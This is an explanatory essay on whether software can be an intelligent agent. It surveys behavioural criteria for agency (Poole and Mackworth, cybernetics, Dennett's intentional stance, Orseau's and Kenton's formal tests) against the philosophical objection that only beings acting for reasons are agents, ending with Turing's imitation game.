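# Can an algorithm be an intelligent agent? Behavioural criteria and the objection that only intentional beings act

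## What "agent", "act" and "intelligent" mean in this dispute

In artificial intelligence, an agent in the broad sense is anything that acts in an environment, such as a robot or a program that trades shares. Philosophers of action mostly reserve the word for agents in the full sense, beings that do things for reasons of their own, and their standard example is a healthy adult human. Hardly anyone denies that software can be an agent in the broad sense. The dispute is over whether a program could be an agent in the full sense, and whether we could tell from its behaviour alone.

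Neither "intelligent" nor "agent" has an agreed definition. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, reported the computer scientist Carl Hewitt's remark that the question "what is an agent?" is as embarrassing for people who work on agents as "what is intelligence?" is for AI researchers. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered some seventy definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one: the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Most of the AI researchers in the collection gave similar definitions, but some psychologists required more. J. Drever wrote in 1952 that even the lowest form of intelligence requires some dim awareness that one's behaviour bears on an objective. A chess program pursues an objective very well but, as far as anyone can tell, is not aware of it, so the choice of definition settles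 much of the dispute.

### Poole's criteria

David Poole and Alan Mackworth, computer scientists at the University of British Columbia, give one of the plainest definitions of "agent" on the behavioural side. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, an opening section of the 2023 edition of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, they define an agent as "something that acts in an environment". Their examples include worms, dogs, thermostats, companies and countries. They also count the wind and rain that erode a landscape, though these arguably do no computing. In their slides for the same edition, *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 1.1* (Poole and Mackworth, 2023), they add books, sentences and single letters, each followed by a question mark, and ask whether a book can do things such as convince or inspire.

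To call something an agent in this sense is to claim very little about it. Acting intelligently is the harder part, and the criteria for it go back to an earlier book. Poole, Mackworth and Goebel (1998), in *Computational Intelligence*, described their whole field as the study of the design of intelligent agents. In slides under the same title, Poole, Mackworth and Goebel (1999) listed four marks of an agent that acts intelligently:

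- it does what suits its goals and circumstances;
- it adjusts when the environment or its goals change;
- it learns from experience;
- it chooses sensibly, given what it can perceive and how much it can compute.

Legg and Hutter credit the list to Poole alone, and "Poole's criteria" is a convenient label. One of the book's running examples is a robot that carries coffee and parcels around an office. It has to find a path between the coffee and Craig's office and decide whether to risk going near the stairs. It cannot see whether Craig is in, so it makes a default assumption about where he is. Over time it should learn which actions are useful and when.

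The 2010 edition of Poole and Mackworth's new textbook keeps the four criteria, in a section again titled *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*. It explains the last criterion, the agent's limits, by noting that an agent typically cannot observe the state of the world directly and has limited memory and time. The 2017 edition adds that an agent acting intelligently takes account of the short-term and long-term consequences of its actions. The 2023 edition includes effects on society and the environment among those consequences, and makes the agent's limits part of the criterion about appropriate action. It also treats intelligence as a matter of degree and the criteria as aspects that contribute to it, rather than as conditions for acting intelligently, so a thermostat no longer has to be classed as either intelligent or not.

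Poole and Mackworth also tightened their wording on how to judge agents. In 2010 and 2017 they wrote that we judge an agent by its actions. In 2023 they wrote that an agent is "judged solely by how it acts", and that agents with the same effect in the world are equally good. This is a behavioural criterion, a test that considers only what a system does, not what goes on inside it. The word "solely" was new, but they had already held in the 2017 version of *What is Artificial Intelligence?* that external behaviour alone defines intelligence.

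Their argument for this starts with a distinction between artificial and fake. A wave that people make by exploding a bomb in the ocean is an artificial but real tsunami, while a tsunami in computer graphics is fake. They suggest that intelligence cannot be faked, because "acting intelligently is being intelligent". They connect this idea with Alan Turing's test, in which a machine must pass for a human in typed conversation, and add that an agent without real intelligence could not fake it on arbitrary topics.

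That last remark, that intelligence cannot be faked, fits poorly with the definition. If behaviour defines intelligence, faking it is impossible by definition, and the remark adds nothing about what an unintelligent agent could do. If the remark is a claim about what machines can in fact do, then behaviour is evidence of intelligence, perhaps overwhelming evidence, and intelligence itself is something else. The tsunami example is a good reason to think that an artificial thing can be the real thing, but it doesn't show that every convincing imitation is.

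The criteria are also less purely behavioural than the slogan implies. To judge whether a choice was sensible given an agent's limits, an observer has to know those limits, and the agent's movements may not reveal them. A long detour could be the best a nearly blind robot can do, or a poor choice by a robot with good cameras.

Goals raise a similar difficulty. In the 2017 chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*, Poole and Mackworth call agents with preferences or goals "purposive" and call the rest "nature". They write that whether an agent is purposive is a modelling assumption. A dog, for example, may need to be modelled with preferences in one application but can be treated as part of nature in another. This is sensible advice for an engineer, but Poole's first criterion is whether actions suit the agent's goals, and a philosopher will want to know whether those goals belong to the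 agent or only to somebody's model of it.

### Appropriate action and a real body

Poole and Mackworth (2026) went further in a January talk, *The Essence of Intelligence is Appropriate Action*. In the subtitle, they deny that the essence is thinking, reasoning, learning or language. Learning had been one of the four criteria since 1998, but here they seem to treat it as a means to acting well. Their agent repeatedly receives an observation, updates its "belief state" and picks an action that changes the environment, which then yields the next observation. In a medical diagnosis program, for instance, the belief state is a probability distribution over the diseases the patient might have.

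The talk also has a claim that one might expect from the other side of the dispute. An agent, Poole and Mackworth hold, needs a real body, because it cannot learn the effects of acting from observational data. They illustrate the point with made-up figures for a hepatitis vaccine. In the whole population 2.8 per cent have hepatitis, and among vaccinated people 9.8 per cent do. A program that only watched might conclude that the vaccine does harm. In fact people mostly get the vaccine where hepatitis is endemic: such places account for 10 per cent of the population but for 97.8 per cent of the vaccinated. If doctors vaccinated people regardless of where they lived, 1.0 per cent would have the disease. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl,

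P(hepatitis | vaccine) = 0.098, but P(hepatitis | do(vaccine)) = 0.010,

where "do" marks something that an agent brings about, as opposed to something that it finds already so.

An agent's body need not be alive or a single object. Poole and Mackworth allow that an agent could use all the sensors and actuators connected to it, provided that it can control the actuators (parts that act on the environment, such as motors and switches). Much software would qualify under this description. The 1998 book already included the example of an "infobot", a program whose environment is a computer network and whose task is to find information there.

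The vaccine example also shows a way round the requirement. The figure of 1.0 per cent comes from a causal model (a diagram of what depends on what, with probabilities attached), and computing it did not require vaccinating anyone. An agent given a correct causal model by its makers could predict the effects of actions it had never tried. Somebody presumably had to intervene in the world to get the model right, but it need not have been the agent. The argument is therefore strong support for experiments but rather weaker support for giving each agent a body.

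The formula that an intelligent agent "maximises its chances of success" is not in the definition that Poole and his co-authors gave in 1998, or in the versions of 2010, 2017 and 2023, though people often credit it to him. In Legg and Hutter's collection, J. S. Albus describes appropriate action as increasing the probability of success, and R. R. Gudwin describes intelligence as allowing a system to maximise it. Russell and Norvig came close in *Artificial Intelligence* (1995), the best-known textbook in the field, when they wrote that, as a first approximation, the right action is the one that makes the agent "most successful".

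The difference can change what an agent should do. Suppose the coffee robot has a short route past the stairs, which gets the coffee there on time in 95 cases out of 100 and wrecks the robot in the other five. A longer route gets it there on time in 90 cases and a little late in ten. If success means coffee on time, the short route maximises the chance of success. In the talk, however, Poole and Mackworth's agent maximises expected utility, an average of how good the possible outcomes are, weighted by their probabilities. They define an outcome's utility as the probability p at which the agent would be indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and a lottery with probability p of the best outcome and 1 − p of the worst. If coffee on time has a utility of 1, late coffee 0.8 and a wrecked robot 0, the short route scores 0.95 and the longer one 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.98. The robot should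 therefore take the longer route, which is surely what "appropriate" was meant to cover.

### What philosophers mean by an action

A person's arm can go up because they are greeting a friend, because somebody has jerked it, or because a researcher has sent a magnetic pulse into their brain. The arm may follow the same path each time, but the person acts only when greeting the friend.

On the standard account in philosophy, usually associated with Donald Davidson, an action is behaviour that the agent's beliefs and desires cause in the right way. Someone who raises an arm to greet a friend wants to greet the friend and believes that raising the arm will do it, and that desire and belief both cause the movement and give the reason for it. The phrase "in the right way" is meant to exclude cases like Davidson's climber, who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and believes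 that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief have caused the movement they would justify, yet he did not let go on purpose. Philosophers have not agreed on what the right way is.

This account has rivals, but they share much with it. Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, describes their shared core as the view that agents act on the basis of reasons, and that these reasons explain what they do. Elizabeth Anscombe, who did not think of reasons as causes, counted an action as intentional if and only if the agent could say, from the first-person point of view, why he or she did it. This view is usually taken to imply that only human beings are agents, since only they have the faculty of reason. Wong reports serious recent challenges to this restriction, partly from people who study how agency evolved and how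 it develops in children.

The loop in Poole and Mackworth's talk resembles this standard account, since their agent's belief state and preferences together produce its actions. Whether the agent meets the account depends on whether a belief state is a belief. A belief is about something, a property that philosophers call intentionality (a wider notion than intention, which is a state of being set on doing something). The numbers in a diagnostic program are about hepatitis too, but perhaps only because doctors and programmers read them that way. John Searle argued in 1980 that computers have only this derived intentionality and lack the original kind that people have. If he was right, the program has the structure that the standard account describes but no real beliefs or preferences. A defender of the program can answer that states which track a patient's diseases, change with the evidence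 and steer the choice of treatment do everything a belief needs to do.

### Algorithms, agents and single actions

Strictly speaking, an algorithm is an abstract procedure, like long division. It has no location and changes nothing until a person or a machine carries it out. If anything acts, it is a running implementation, meaning a particular computer executing a particular program, with inputs and outputs that connect it to something else. A written-down algorithm is much like the book in Poole and Mackworth's slides, which can affect people who read it but otherwise does nothing.

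*Intelligence across humans and machines* (2023) recounts a useful distinction from Russell and Norvig's textbook between an agent's function, its program and its hardware. The agent function determines which action the agent takes in response to whatever it perceives. A program implements the function and runs on hardware with sensors and actuators. Countless programs can implement the same function, some more efficient or compact than others. On a purely behavioural criterion, they must all be classified the same way, as long as differences in speed and the like do not show in their behaviour. Anyone who thinks that one could be intelligent and another not has to base that distinction on the program or the hardware.

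Poole and Mackworth also refer to the running system when they define a computational agent as one whose decisions can be explained as computation, that is, broken down into primitive operations that a physical device could carry out. The brain may be such a device. They leave open whether all intelligent agents are computational.

Two questions about a running system are easy to confuse, and Wong's paper is mostly about keeping them apart. The problem of agenthood is whether the system can act at all. The problem of action is whether a particular stretch of its behaviour is an exercise of its agency or something that merely happens to it. The greeting and the jerked arm belong to the problem of action. Philosophers have spent nearly all their effort on that problem because they took their examples from healthy adults, whose status as agents nobody questions. For a program, the problem of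 agenthood has to be settled first. Wong contrasts an output that a system produces through learning with one that comes from a glitch in a circuit, but this contrast does not establish that the system was active in any substantial sense in the first case, because none of a system's outputs are actions unless it is an agent.

Wong therefore puts agenthood first, though he concedes that nobody can decide whether a system is an agent without some idea of what its actions would be. In practice the two questions have to be worked out together, as they are with infants and animals. He also notes that his opponents, AI researchers, tend to be cautious about saying their systems have genuine intelligence or understanding, yet call the same systems agents without hesitation. He suspects this is a historical accident, because Searle made understanding a famous problem and agency had no such critic.

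Wong describes two ways of deciding whether something is an agent. Researchers who take the behavioural approach can only watch the system and perhaps interact with it, like a field biologist meeting a new species. Turing's test is one version of this approach. Another uses the intentional stance, Daniel Dennett's name for predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs and desires. On this version, a system is an agent if we cannot make good sense of its behaviour any other way. The architectural approach is more like physiology. Researchers start from clear cases of agents, ask what internal organisation makes them agents, and look for the same organisation elsewhere. Wong counts the faculty of reason, central control by a nervous system and the self-maintenance of a living thing as architectural criteria, because each is a test of how a system works inside.

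Wong finds fault with both approaches. Behavioural tests let in too much, since people readily see agency where there is none. Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed in 1944 that viewers attribute agency even to simple geometric figures that seem to move about. Architectural tests risk chauvinism, because the clear cases of agents are all humans and other animals, and nobody has shown that a quite different organisation could not support agency. Wong concludes that judging any artificial system requires evidence about both its behaviour and its architecture. His main argument against relying on behaviour alone is that if we found no plausible internal basis for a system's agency, we would surely stop attributing agency to it, however well it had behaved. Many people would, but Poole and Mackworth would not if they mean "solely", and Wong gives them no independent reason to change their minds.

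### The argument for software agency

With these distinctions in place, the case for intelligent software agents goes as follows.

1. Anything that acts in an environment is an agent.
2. Some running programs act in an environment.
3. An agent acts intelligently to the degree that it meets Poole's criteria.
4. Some of the programs in premise 2 meet those criteria to a considerable degree.
5. An agent that acts intelligently is intelligent, whatever goes on inside it.
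6. So some running programs are intelligent agents.

Critics who find the broad sense of "agent" too wide to be useful attack premise 1, and their best examples are the wind and the rain. Most philosophical objections, though, are to premise 2. On the standard account, a program acts only if its beliefs and desires cause its behaviour in the right way, and Searle objects that a program has no beliefs or desires of its own. The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker denies premise 2 because she holds that a machine lacks a first-person point of view. Anyone who, like Drever, requires awareness will reject premise 3, since a system could meet all of Poole's criteria without being aware.

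Testing programs may not settle premise 4, because the criteria it relies on include the phrase "its goals". Those who tie agency to life object to this premise, and often to premise 2 as well. They argue that only a living thing has goals of its own, which come from what it needs to stay alive, and that a program's goals belong to the people who made it or use it. One objection to premise 5 is a thought experiment about a machine that behaves faultlessly by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Wong's point about missing architecture is another.

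The argument is valid only if "act" means the same thing throughout. If it has the broad sense, premises 1 and 2 are nearly trivial, but Searle or Baker could then accept the conclusion, at least its use of "agent", without changing their views. The conclusion is substantive if "act" has the full sense, but premise 2 is then exactly what they deny, and defending it requires an argument about a particular program.

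## The thermostat and the homing torpedo

The definition of an agent in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* covers thermostats and even the wind and the rain, so it is unclear what it leaves out. A stone lying still is not an agent, but one that rolls downhill and flattens the grass seems to have done something to its environment.

Such a wide definition does little harm if Poole's criteria determine which agents are intelligent, but those criteria refer to the agent's goals. A dog has goals, the rain presumably doesn't, and the thermostat and the homing torpedo are somewhere in between. Philosophers and engineers have argued about such machines since the 1940s.

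### Purpose as feedback

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow tried to say which things have purposes without looking inside them. The paper drew on Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, they had tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. The device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between a present state and an intended one. The paper helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

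The three authors considered only what an object does to its surroundings and how this depends on what happens to it. They defined behaviour as any change in an object relative to its surroundings. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it, and passive if the energy comes from elsewhere, as with a thrown ball. Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". They defined a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event.

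They held that not all machines are purposeful in this sense. A roulette wheel is purposeless by design. A clock serves its owner's purposes, but its movement is not directed toward any particular final condition, and a gun can be fired at random. But a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is "intrinsically purposeful".

Negative feedback makes the difference. The torpedo receives signals from its target, and the further it is off course, the more it corrects. A thermostat is a cruder case. It switches the heater on when the room is colder than the set temperature, and the resulting warmth causes it to switch the heater off again. Rosenblueth and his co-authors called behaviour controlled in this way "teleological". The word had fallen into disrepute because it suggested that a future event could cause a present one, but in a feedback device the present error causes the correction.

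They also ranked feedback behaviour by how much prediction it involves. An amoeba only follows the source it reacts to. A cat runs towards where the mouse is going to be, and a person who throws a stone at a moving target has to foresee the paths of both the stone and the target. Machines with and without prediction already existed, so the same classification covered animals and machines.

The best argument for this approach was a hypothesis about the brain. A machine that follows a moving light may overshoot, receive an even stronger signal to turn back, and overshoot further on the other side, until its swings are so wide that it misses the light. Similarly, when patients with disease of the cerebellum carry a glass of water to their mouth, the hand swings further as the glass gets closer, and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the main function of the cerebellum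 is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. Whether or not they were right, comparing the patient to the machine had given physiologists a new idea they could test.

The definition of purpose was weaker, as they partly admitted. They called it relatively vague and "operationally largely meaningless", but thought the concept too useful to give up. They pointed out that a person who picks up a glass selects a purpose, not a series of muscle contractions, and held that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact, not a matter of interpretation. This may well be true of people, but it is a fact about what happens inside a person, which they had set out to exclude from their analysis.

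### Taylor's objections and the reply

Richard Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, examined these definitions one by one. He noted that if behaviour is any change with respect to the surroundings, a static object such as a milestone behaves whenever a cart moves past it. He also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

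Cases that support this doubt are easy to find. Suppose a clock's spring runs down and the clock stops on the stroke of midnight on New Year's Eve. The clock supplied its own energy and reached a final condition in exact correlation with another event. Under the 1943 definition, it can therefore be interpreted as having aimed at midnight, though the paper treats clocks as an example of machines without purpose. A strict requirement of feedback would exclude the clock, but the paper is inconsistent on this point. It says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, yet it also includes a class of purposeful behaviour without it, such as a snake's strike, which is too fast to correct.

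The definition is also hard to apply when the goal does not exist. A man groping in the dark for matches clearly has a purpose. But if there are no matches in the room, he cannot reach any correlation with them or receive signals from them.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, remarking that there seemed to be little in their paper to which he did not "emphatically object". They conceded some points about the classification and allowed for passive purposeful behaviour, such as the movement of a compass needle, but kept their main position. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter of the book *The Things We Do*, quotes their example of a car that follows a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down. Rosenblueth and Wiener asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical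 sense organs and controls guided the car instead of a human driver.

In a rejoinder, Taylor said that an agent behaves purposefully only if it desires some future state of affairs and believes that its behaviour will help to bring it about. He added that people need not watch their own behaviour to find out what they are aiming at. He also mentioned that in 1917 the philosopher R. B. Perry had discussed virtually the same thesis as the cyberneticians', with a thermostat and a steam-engine governor as examples.

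Taylor had the better argument about the definition, and his opponents weakened their position further by conceding that a compass needle can seek north. It is then hard to deny that a stone seeks the ground, and calling the torpedo "purposeful" no longer tells us much about it.

Rosenblueth and Wiener were right about the car, but only if the analysis covers one short chase. During that chase, the man on the road has to get out of the way whether a person or a mechanism is steering. But a driver who has mistaken the man for somebody else may brake on seeing his face, and a driver who loses sight of him may go and wait outside his house. A car with a simple mechanism for following a moving object does neither. So there is an important difference between the two, at least for the machines of 1950, and it shows in their behaviour when they are observed for longer.

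Neither side settled what purpose is. Taylor's account excludes the torpedo only if torpedoes cannot have beliefs and desires, and he used "belief" very broadly. He wrote that a man whose chair collapses under him believed it would hold him, even if the man had never thought about the chair. If a belief can be perhaps little more than a readiness to behave as though something were true, it is unclear why a torpedo that turns left does not believe that the ship is on the left.

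### What a thermostat might believe

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, went further. He wrote in 1979 that even a machine as simple as a thermostat can be said to have beliefs. He ascribed three to it: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is all right. He ascribed no other beliefs to it, including beliefs about its own beliefs.

McCarthy held that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate if it conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps somebody understand, predict or repair the machine. He admitted that nobody needs to speak of beliefs to understand a thermostat, but he still thought it legitimate to ascribe them to one. Such a simple case makes it clear what one is doing when one ascribes a belief.

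Searle quoted McCarthy's remark in 1980 and thought it absurd. For the remark to be true, the lump of metal on the wall would need to have beliefs in the same sense as his family did, beliefs that could be strong or weak, anxious or secure. Searle argued that the study of the mind starts from facts like these: people have beliefs and thermostats do not, so a theory that implies otherwise must be false.

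McCarthy's own standard of legitimacy seems to count against him here, because ascribing a belief to a thermostat hardly conveys the same information as ascribing it to a person. If we learn that someone's aunt believes the room is too cold, we learn something about whether she will fetch a cardigan, shut the window, complain, or politely say that she is fine, depending on what else she believes and wants. When a thermostat "believes" that the room is too cold, we learn only that it turns on the heater. But this objection depends on how little a thermostat can do, so it weakens as machines become more versatile. Searle's appeal to what everyone knows about thermostats gives no guidance on those machines, because people disagree about them.

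Dennett made the ascription depend on whether it helps prediction. He distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, one applies the laws of physics to what one knows of the thing's physical makeup. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as designed, so that an alarm clock set for seven will ring at seven. From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predicts that it will act to satisfy those wants. Hardly anyone could follow the electronics of a chess computer during a game, but an opponent who assumes that it wants to win and has noticed the threat to its queen will predict its moves rather well.

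Dennett was aware that almost anything can be described in these terms. One could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, but anyone could predict that it will stay there without mentioning its wishes. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) make a similar point about a falling stone in *Agents and Devices*. Anyone who says that the stone wants to reach the ground must still explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's physics gives the path directly.

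They report that Dennett considers the thermostat the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. It is a borderline case because the descriptions "heat when the temperature is below the set value" and "keep the temperature near the set value" are about equally simple. Their clearest case for the intentional stance is a part of the Go program AlphaGo that selects a move from the board position without searching ahead. A mechanical description would consist mostly of a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas the goal of winning takes a few words to state.

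Critics object that the intentional stance makes agency depend on what is convenient for the observer. To predict what a torpedo will do, a sailor on the target ship needs to attribute desires to it, but an engineer with a wiring diagram does not, and it would be odd if the torpedo were an agent only for the sailor. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) summarises the stance as roughly the claim that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent.

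Dennett argued that observers choose their stance, but not whether it works. He imagined Martians who could predict every human movement from physics alone, including exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move when he places an order for shares. They would still miss something real if they did not see that quite different movements of his fingers or vocal cords would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market.

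This reply works for the stockbroker, who could reach his goal in indefinitely many ways. It is weaker for the thermostat, which has only one way of warming a room, so describing it as having goals reveals no further pattern. Dennett could accept that, because he was content with borderline cases. His disagreement with Searle was more basic. Searle wanted to know whether the thing really has beliefs, while Dennett thought there was nothing left to find out once we know how well and how widely the intentional stance predicts its behaviour.

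### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau and colleagues turned the intentional stance into a calculation. They treat "agent" and "device" as two rival explanations of a record of behaviour. A device responds to its inputs according to some rule, while an agent does what is best for some goal, perhaps with occasional mistakes. If both explanations are equally probable at the start, Bayes' rule gives

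P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

In an example with invented numbers, a sailor on a ship watches an object in the water. The ship changes course four times, and each time the object turns towards it. Suppose an agent trying to hit the ship would turn the right way nine times out of ten, while a device running through a fixed pattern of turns unrelated to the ship would do so half the time. The four turns then have a probability of 0.9⁴ = 0.656 if the object is an agent and 0.5⁴ = 0.0625 if it is such a device. If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the object is an agent is now 0.656 / (0.656 + 0.0625) = 0.91.

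An engineer on the same ship thinks of another device, which steers towards whichever side is louder and would also turn the right way nine times out of ten. If the engineer gives the two devices equal weight, the probability of the four turns on the device explanation is the average of 0.0625 and 0.656, or 0.359. The probability of an agent drops to 0.656 / (0.656 + 0.359) = 0.65. More turns of the same kind would not take it above two-thirds, because the second device would make them as often as the agent would. If the engineer also considers a second goal for the agent, such as reaching a harbour, which predicts the turns no better than chance, the agent explanation averages 0.359 as well and the probability of an agent falls to 0.50, even though the object's behaviour has not changed.

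Orseau and colleagues used a yellow triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device explanation allowed the triangle to react only to its last move and whatever was in front of it, while the agent explanation allowed it only to head for one of the balloons. The table gives each explanation's misfit, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the triangle's path. A lower misfit is better, and a difference of 6.9 makes one explanation about a thousand times as probable as the other.

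| What the triangle did | Misfit as device | Misfit as agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon, where 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Followed the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Headed for magenta, then changed to green | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
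| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (probability 0.92) |

Most of these classifications are what a person would expect. The roundabout route to the blue balloon was still classified as an agent's, which is encouraging because agents need not be perfect. But the change from magenta to green was classified as an agent's path only because the calculation allowed for occasional changes of goal. Without that allowance, the misfit for an agent was 92.1, much worse than for a device. The circles and the wall-following look purposeless partly because the list of goals contained only balloons, so a night watchman making his rounds might also have been classified as a device.

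Longer lists do not completely solve the problem. Orseau and colleagues also consider a list of every rule that a computer could follow, with shorter rules treated as more probable. This list includes devices that work out the best action for a goal, exactly as an agent would. Anyone can therefore redescribe an agent as a device by using a description of limited extra length, and the evidence can never count against the device by more than that extra length allows. To weaken this effect, they suggest penalising rules that take long to compute.

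They accept that the result depends on the observer, since in their view every physical system can be described in both ways and the probability reflects the observer's background knowledge and biases. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), which develops another mathematical version of Dennett's idea, goes further. It points out that a system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways, and it questions whether methods that take agents and non-agents as given classes can tell them apart even in principle. The calculation therefore makes the charge against Dennett more precise without refuting it. It shows which assumptions led an observer to a verdict, so two observers who disagree can at least find out why.

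### Rewiring the heater

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, give the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe, which makes it perfect for reducing the flow of water. They use it to argue that if we consider only what a system actually does, we may mistake a coincidence for a goal. They also note that compression, which they take to be the basis of Orseau's definition, cannot help with a system that makes a single yes-or-no choice, because the description of its behaviour cannot be made any shorter.

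They instead ask what the system would do if its actions had different effects. On their definition, an agent would change its policy (the rule by which it chooses what to do) if it could find out about the difference. A firm that learns that its customers have become more sensitive to price will probably charge a different price, whereas the rock would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

They illustrate the idea with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intends with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way with probability 0.25. Trying to go right therefore gets it the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and trying to go left with probability 0.30. If an experimenter then puts the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, the two probabilities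 swap, and a mouse that has learned this from repeated trials should try to go left.

Further experiments can reveal what the mouse is after. Suppose the experimenter makes the cheese arrive regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, such a procedure correctly identifies which variables are decisions and which are goals. The assumptions are strong. For example, agents must always choose the best policy, and the experimenter must be able to alter every relevant mechanism in a way the agents can respond to. The outcome also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. Still, the method partly answers the worry that a system's goals exist only in somebody's model of it, because an experiment can show that a model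 ascribes the wrong goal.

Suppose a thermostat is set to 20 degrees, the room is at 18, and somebody has secretly rewired the heater so that it cools. The thermostat switches the heater on, the room gets colder, and so the heater stays on. The negative feedback has become positive, although nobody has touched the thermostat. On the 1943 account, the thermostat seems to have lost its purpose. For Kenton and colleagues, it was not an agent even before the rewiring, because it would not have adapted to such a change.

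Kenton and colleagues reach a different verdict when they include the designers. If the designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would probably have made a thermostat that switches it on when the room is too warm. The combination of the thermostat and the process that created it does adapt, so it counts as an agent. The same reasoning applies to the torpedo. If somebody crosses the connections to its rudder, it will turn away from the ship, but engineers who had known about the crossed connections would have built it differently. Kenton and colleagues extend the point to programs that no longer learn after training.

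The thermostat may contribute nothing to this combination. A plumber who picks a rock to block a pipe would have picked a larger one for a wider pipe, so the rock and the plumber together also pass the test. In both cases a human does all the adapting. Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. Taylor and Searle could agree, and add that this is why the purpose belongs to the designers.

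Rain is an agent in the broad sense, but it does not pass the test, because it would fall in the same way whatever it did to the landscape and it has no designer who would have made it fall differently. A thermostat, however, needs only a small addition to pass the test on its own. Suppose it checks after ten minutes whether the room has moved towards the set temperature and, if not, reverses its rule for switching the heater on and off. When somebody rewires the heater, this thermostat adapts without help from its designers.

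The thermostat would cope with few other changes. If the heater took an hour to warm the room, the thermostat would needlessly reverse its rule every ten minutes. People also fail to adapt to some changes, so it makes more sense to ask how wide a range of changes a system can handle than whether it passes or fails. Searle could still reasonably object that a timer and a reversing switch are not a belief about the room.

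## The player of Turing's imitation game

Few people want to credit a thermostat with a mind, because it does so little. A machine that can talk about any topic its questioner chooses is a harder case. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed judging machines by such talk alone.

Turing began with the question "Can machines think?" He wrote that answering it from the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think" would require something like an opinion poll, which he thought absurd. He instead asked how well a machine could do in a guessing game, a question he considered closely related and much less ambiguous.

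### How the game works

The game is first described with three human players. An interrogator sits in a room apart from a man and a woman, knows them only as X and Y, and has to work out which is which by asking questions. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and might say, for instance, that his longest strands of hair are nine inches long. The woman tries to help, probably by telling the truth, but insisting that she is the woman gains her little because the man can say the same. They communicate in writing, ideally by teleprinter, so that their voices don't reveal who is who.

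A machine then takes the man's part. Turing replaced the original question, "Can machines think?", with whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often as in the game between a man and a woman.

Later in the paper Turing has a man play against the machine, which has led to some argument about whether the machine must pretend to be a woman. Copeland (2004), in his introduction to a reprint of the paper, thinks this unlikely. On his reading, the game between the man and the woman sets the standard for scoring. In most later experiments, a machine and a person both claim to be human.

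Turing restricted the game to text to draw a fairly sharp line between a person's physical and intellectual capacities. He saw little point in dressing up a thinking machine in artificial flesh. The questions can cover almost any subject, including poetry, chess and arithmetic. In one of his sample exchanges, the witness takes about 30 seconds to add 34957 and 70764 and answers 105621, which is too low by 100. Turing expected a good player to make mistakes on purpose, because the interrogator could identify a machine that always gave the right sum.

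He also predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (half his estimate for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*) would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. He thought that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. *Who are you?* (2026) rightly treats the 70 per cent figure as a prediction separate from the test, though it is often cited as the pass mark. Turing became more cautious about the test itself. According to Proudfoot (2024), in *The Turing Test*, he said in 1952 that it would be at least 100 years before a machine passed with no restrictions on the questions.

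### Jefferson's sonnet and Lady Lovelace's engine

The brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson argued in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing replied that, on the most extreme version of this view, one can be sure that a machine thinks only by being the machine, and the same holds for other people. People avoid this conclusion by adopting a "polite convention that everyone thinks", and Turing expected Jefferson to accept the game rather than deny that other people have minds.

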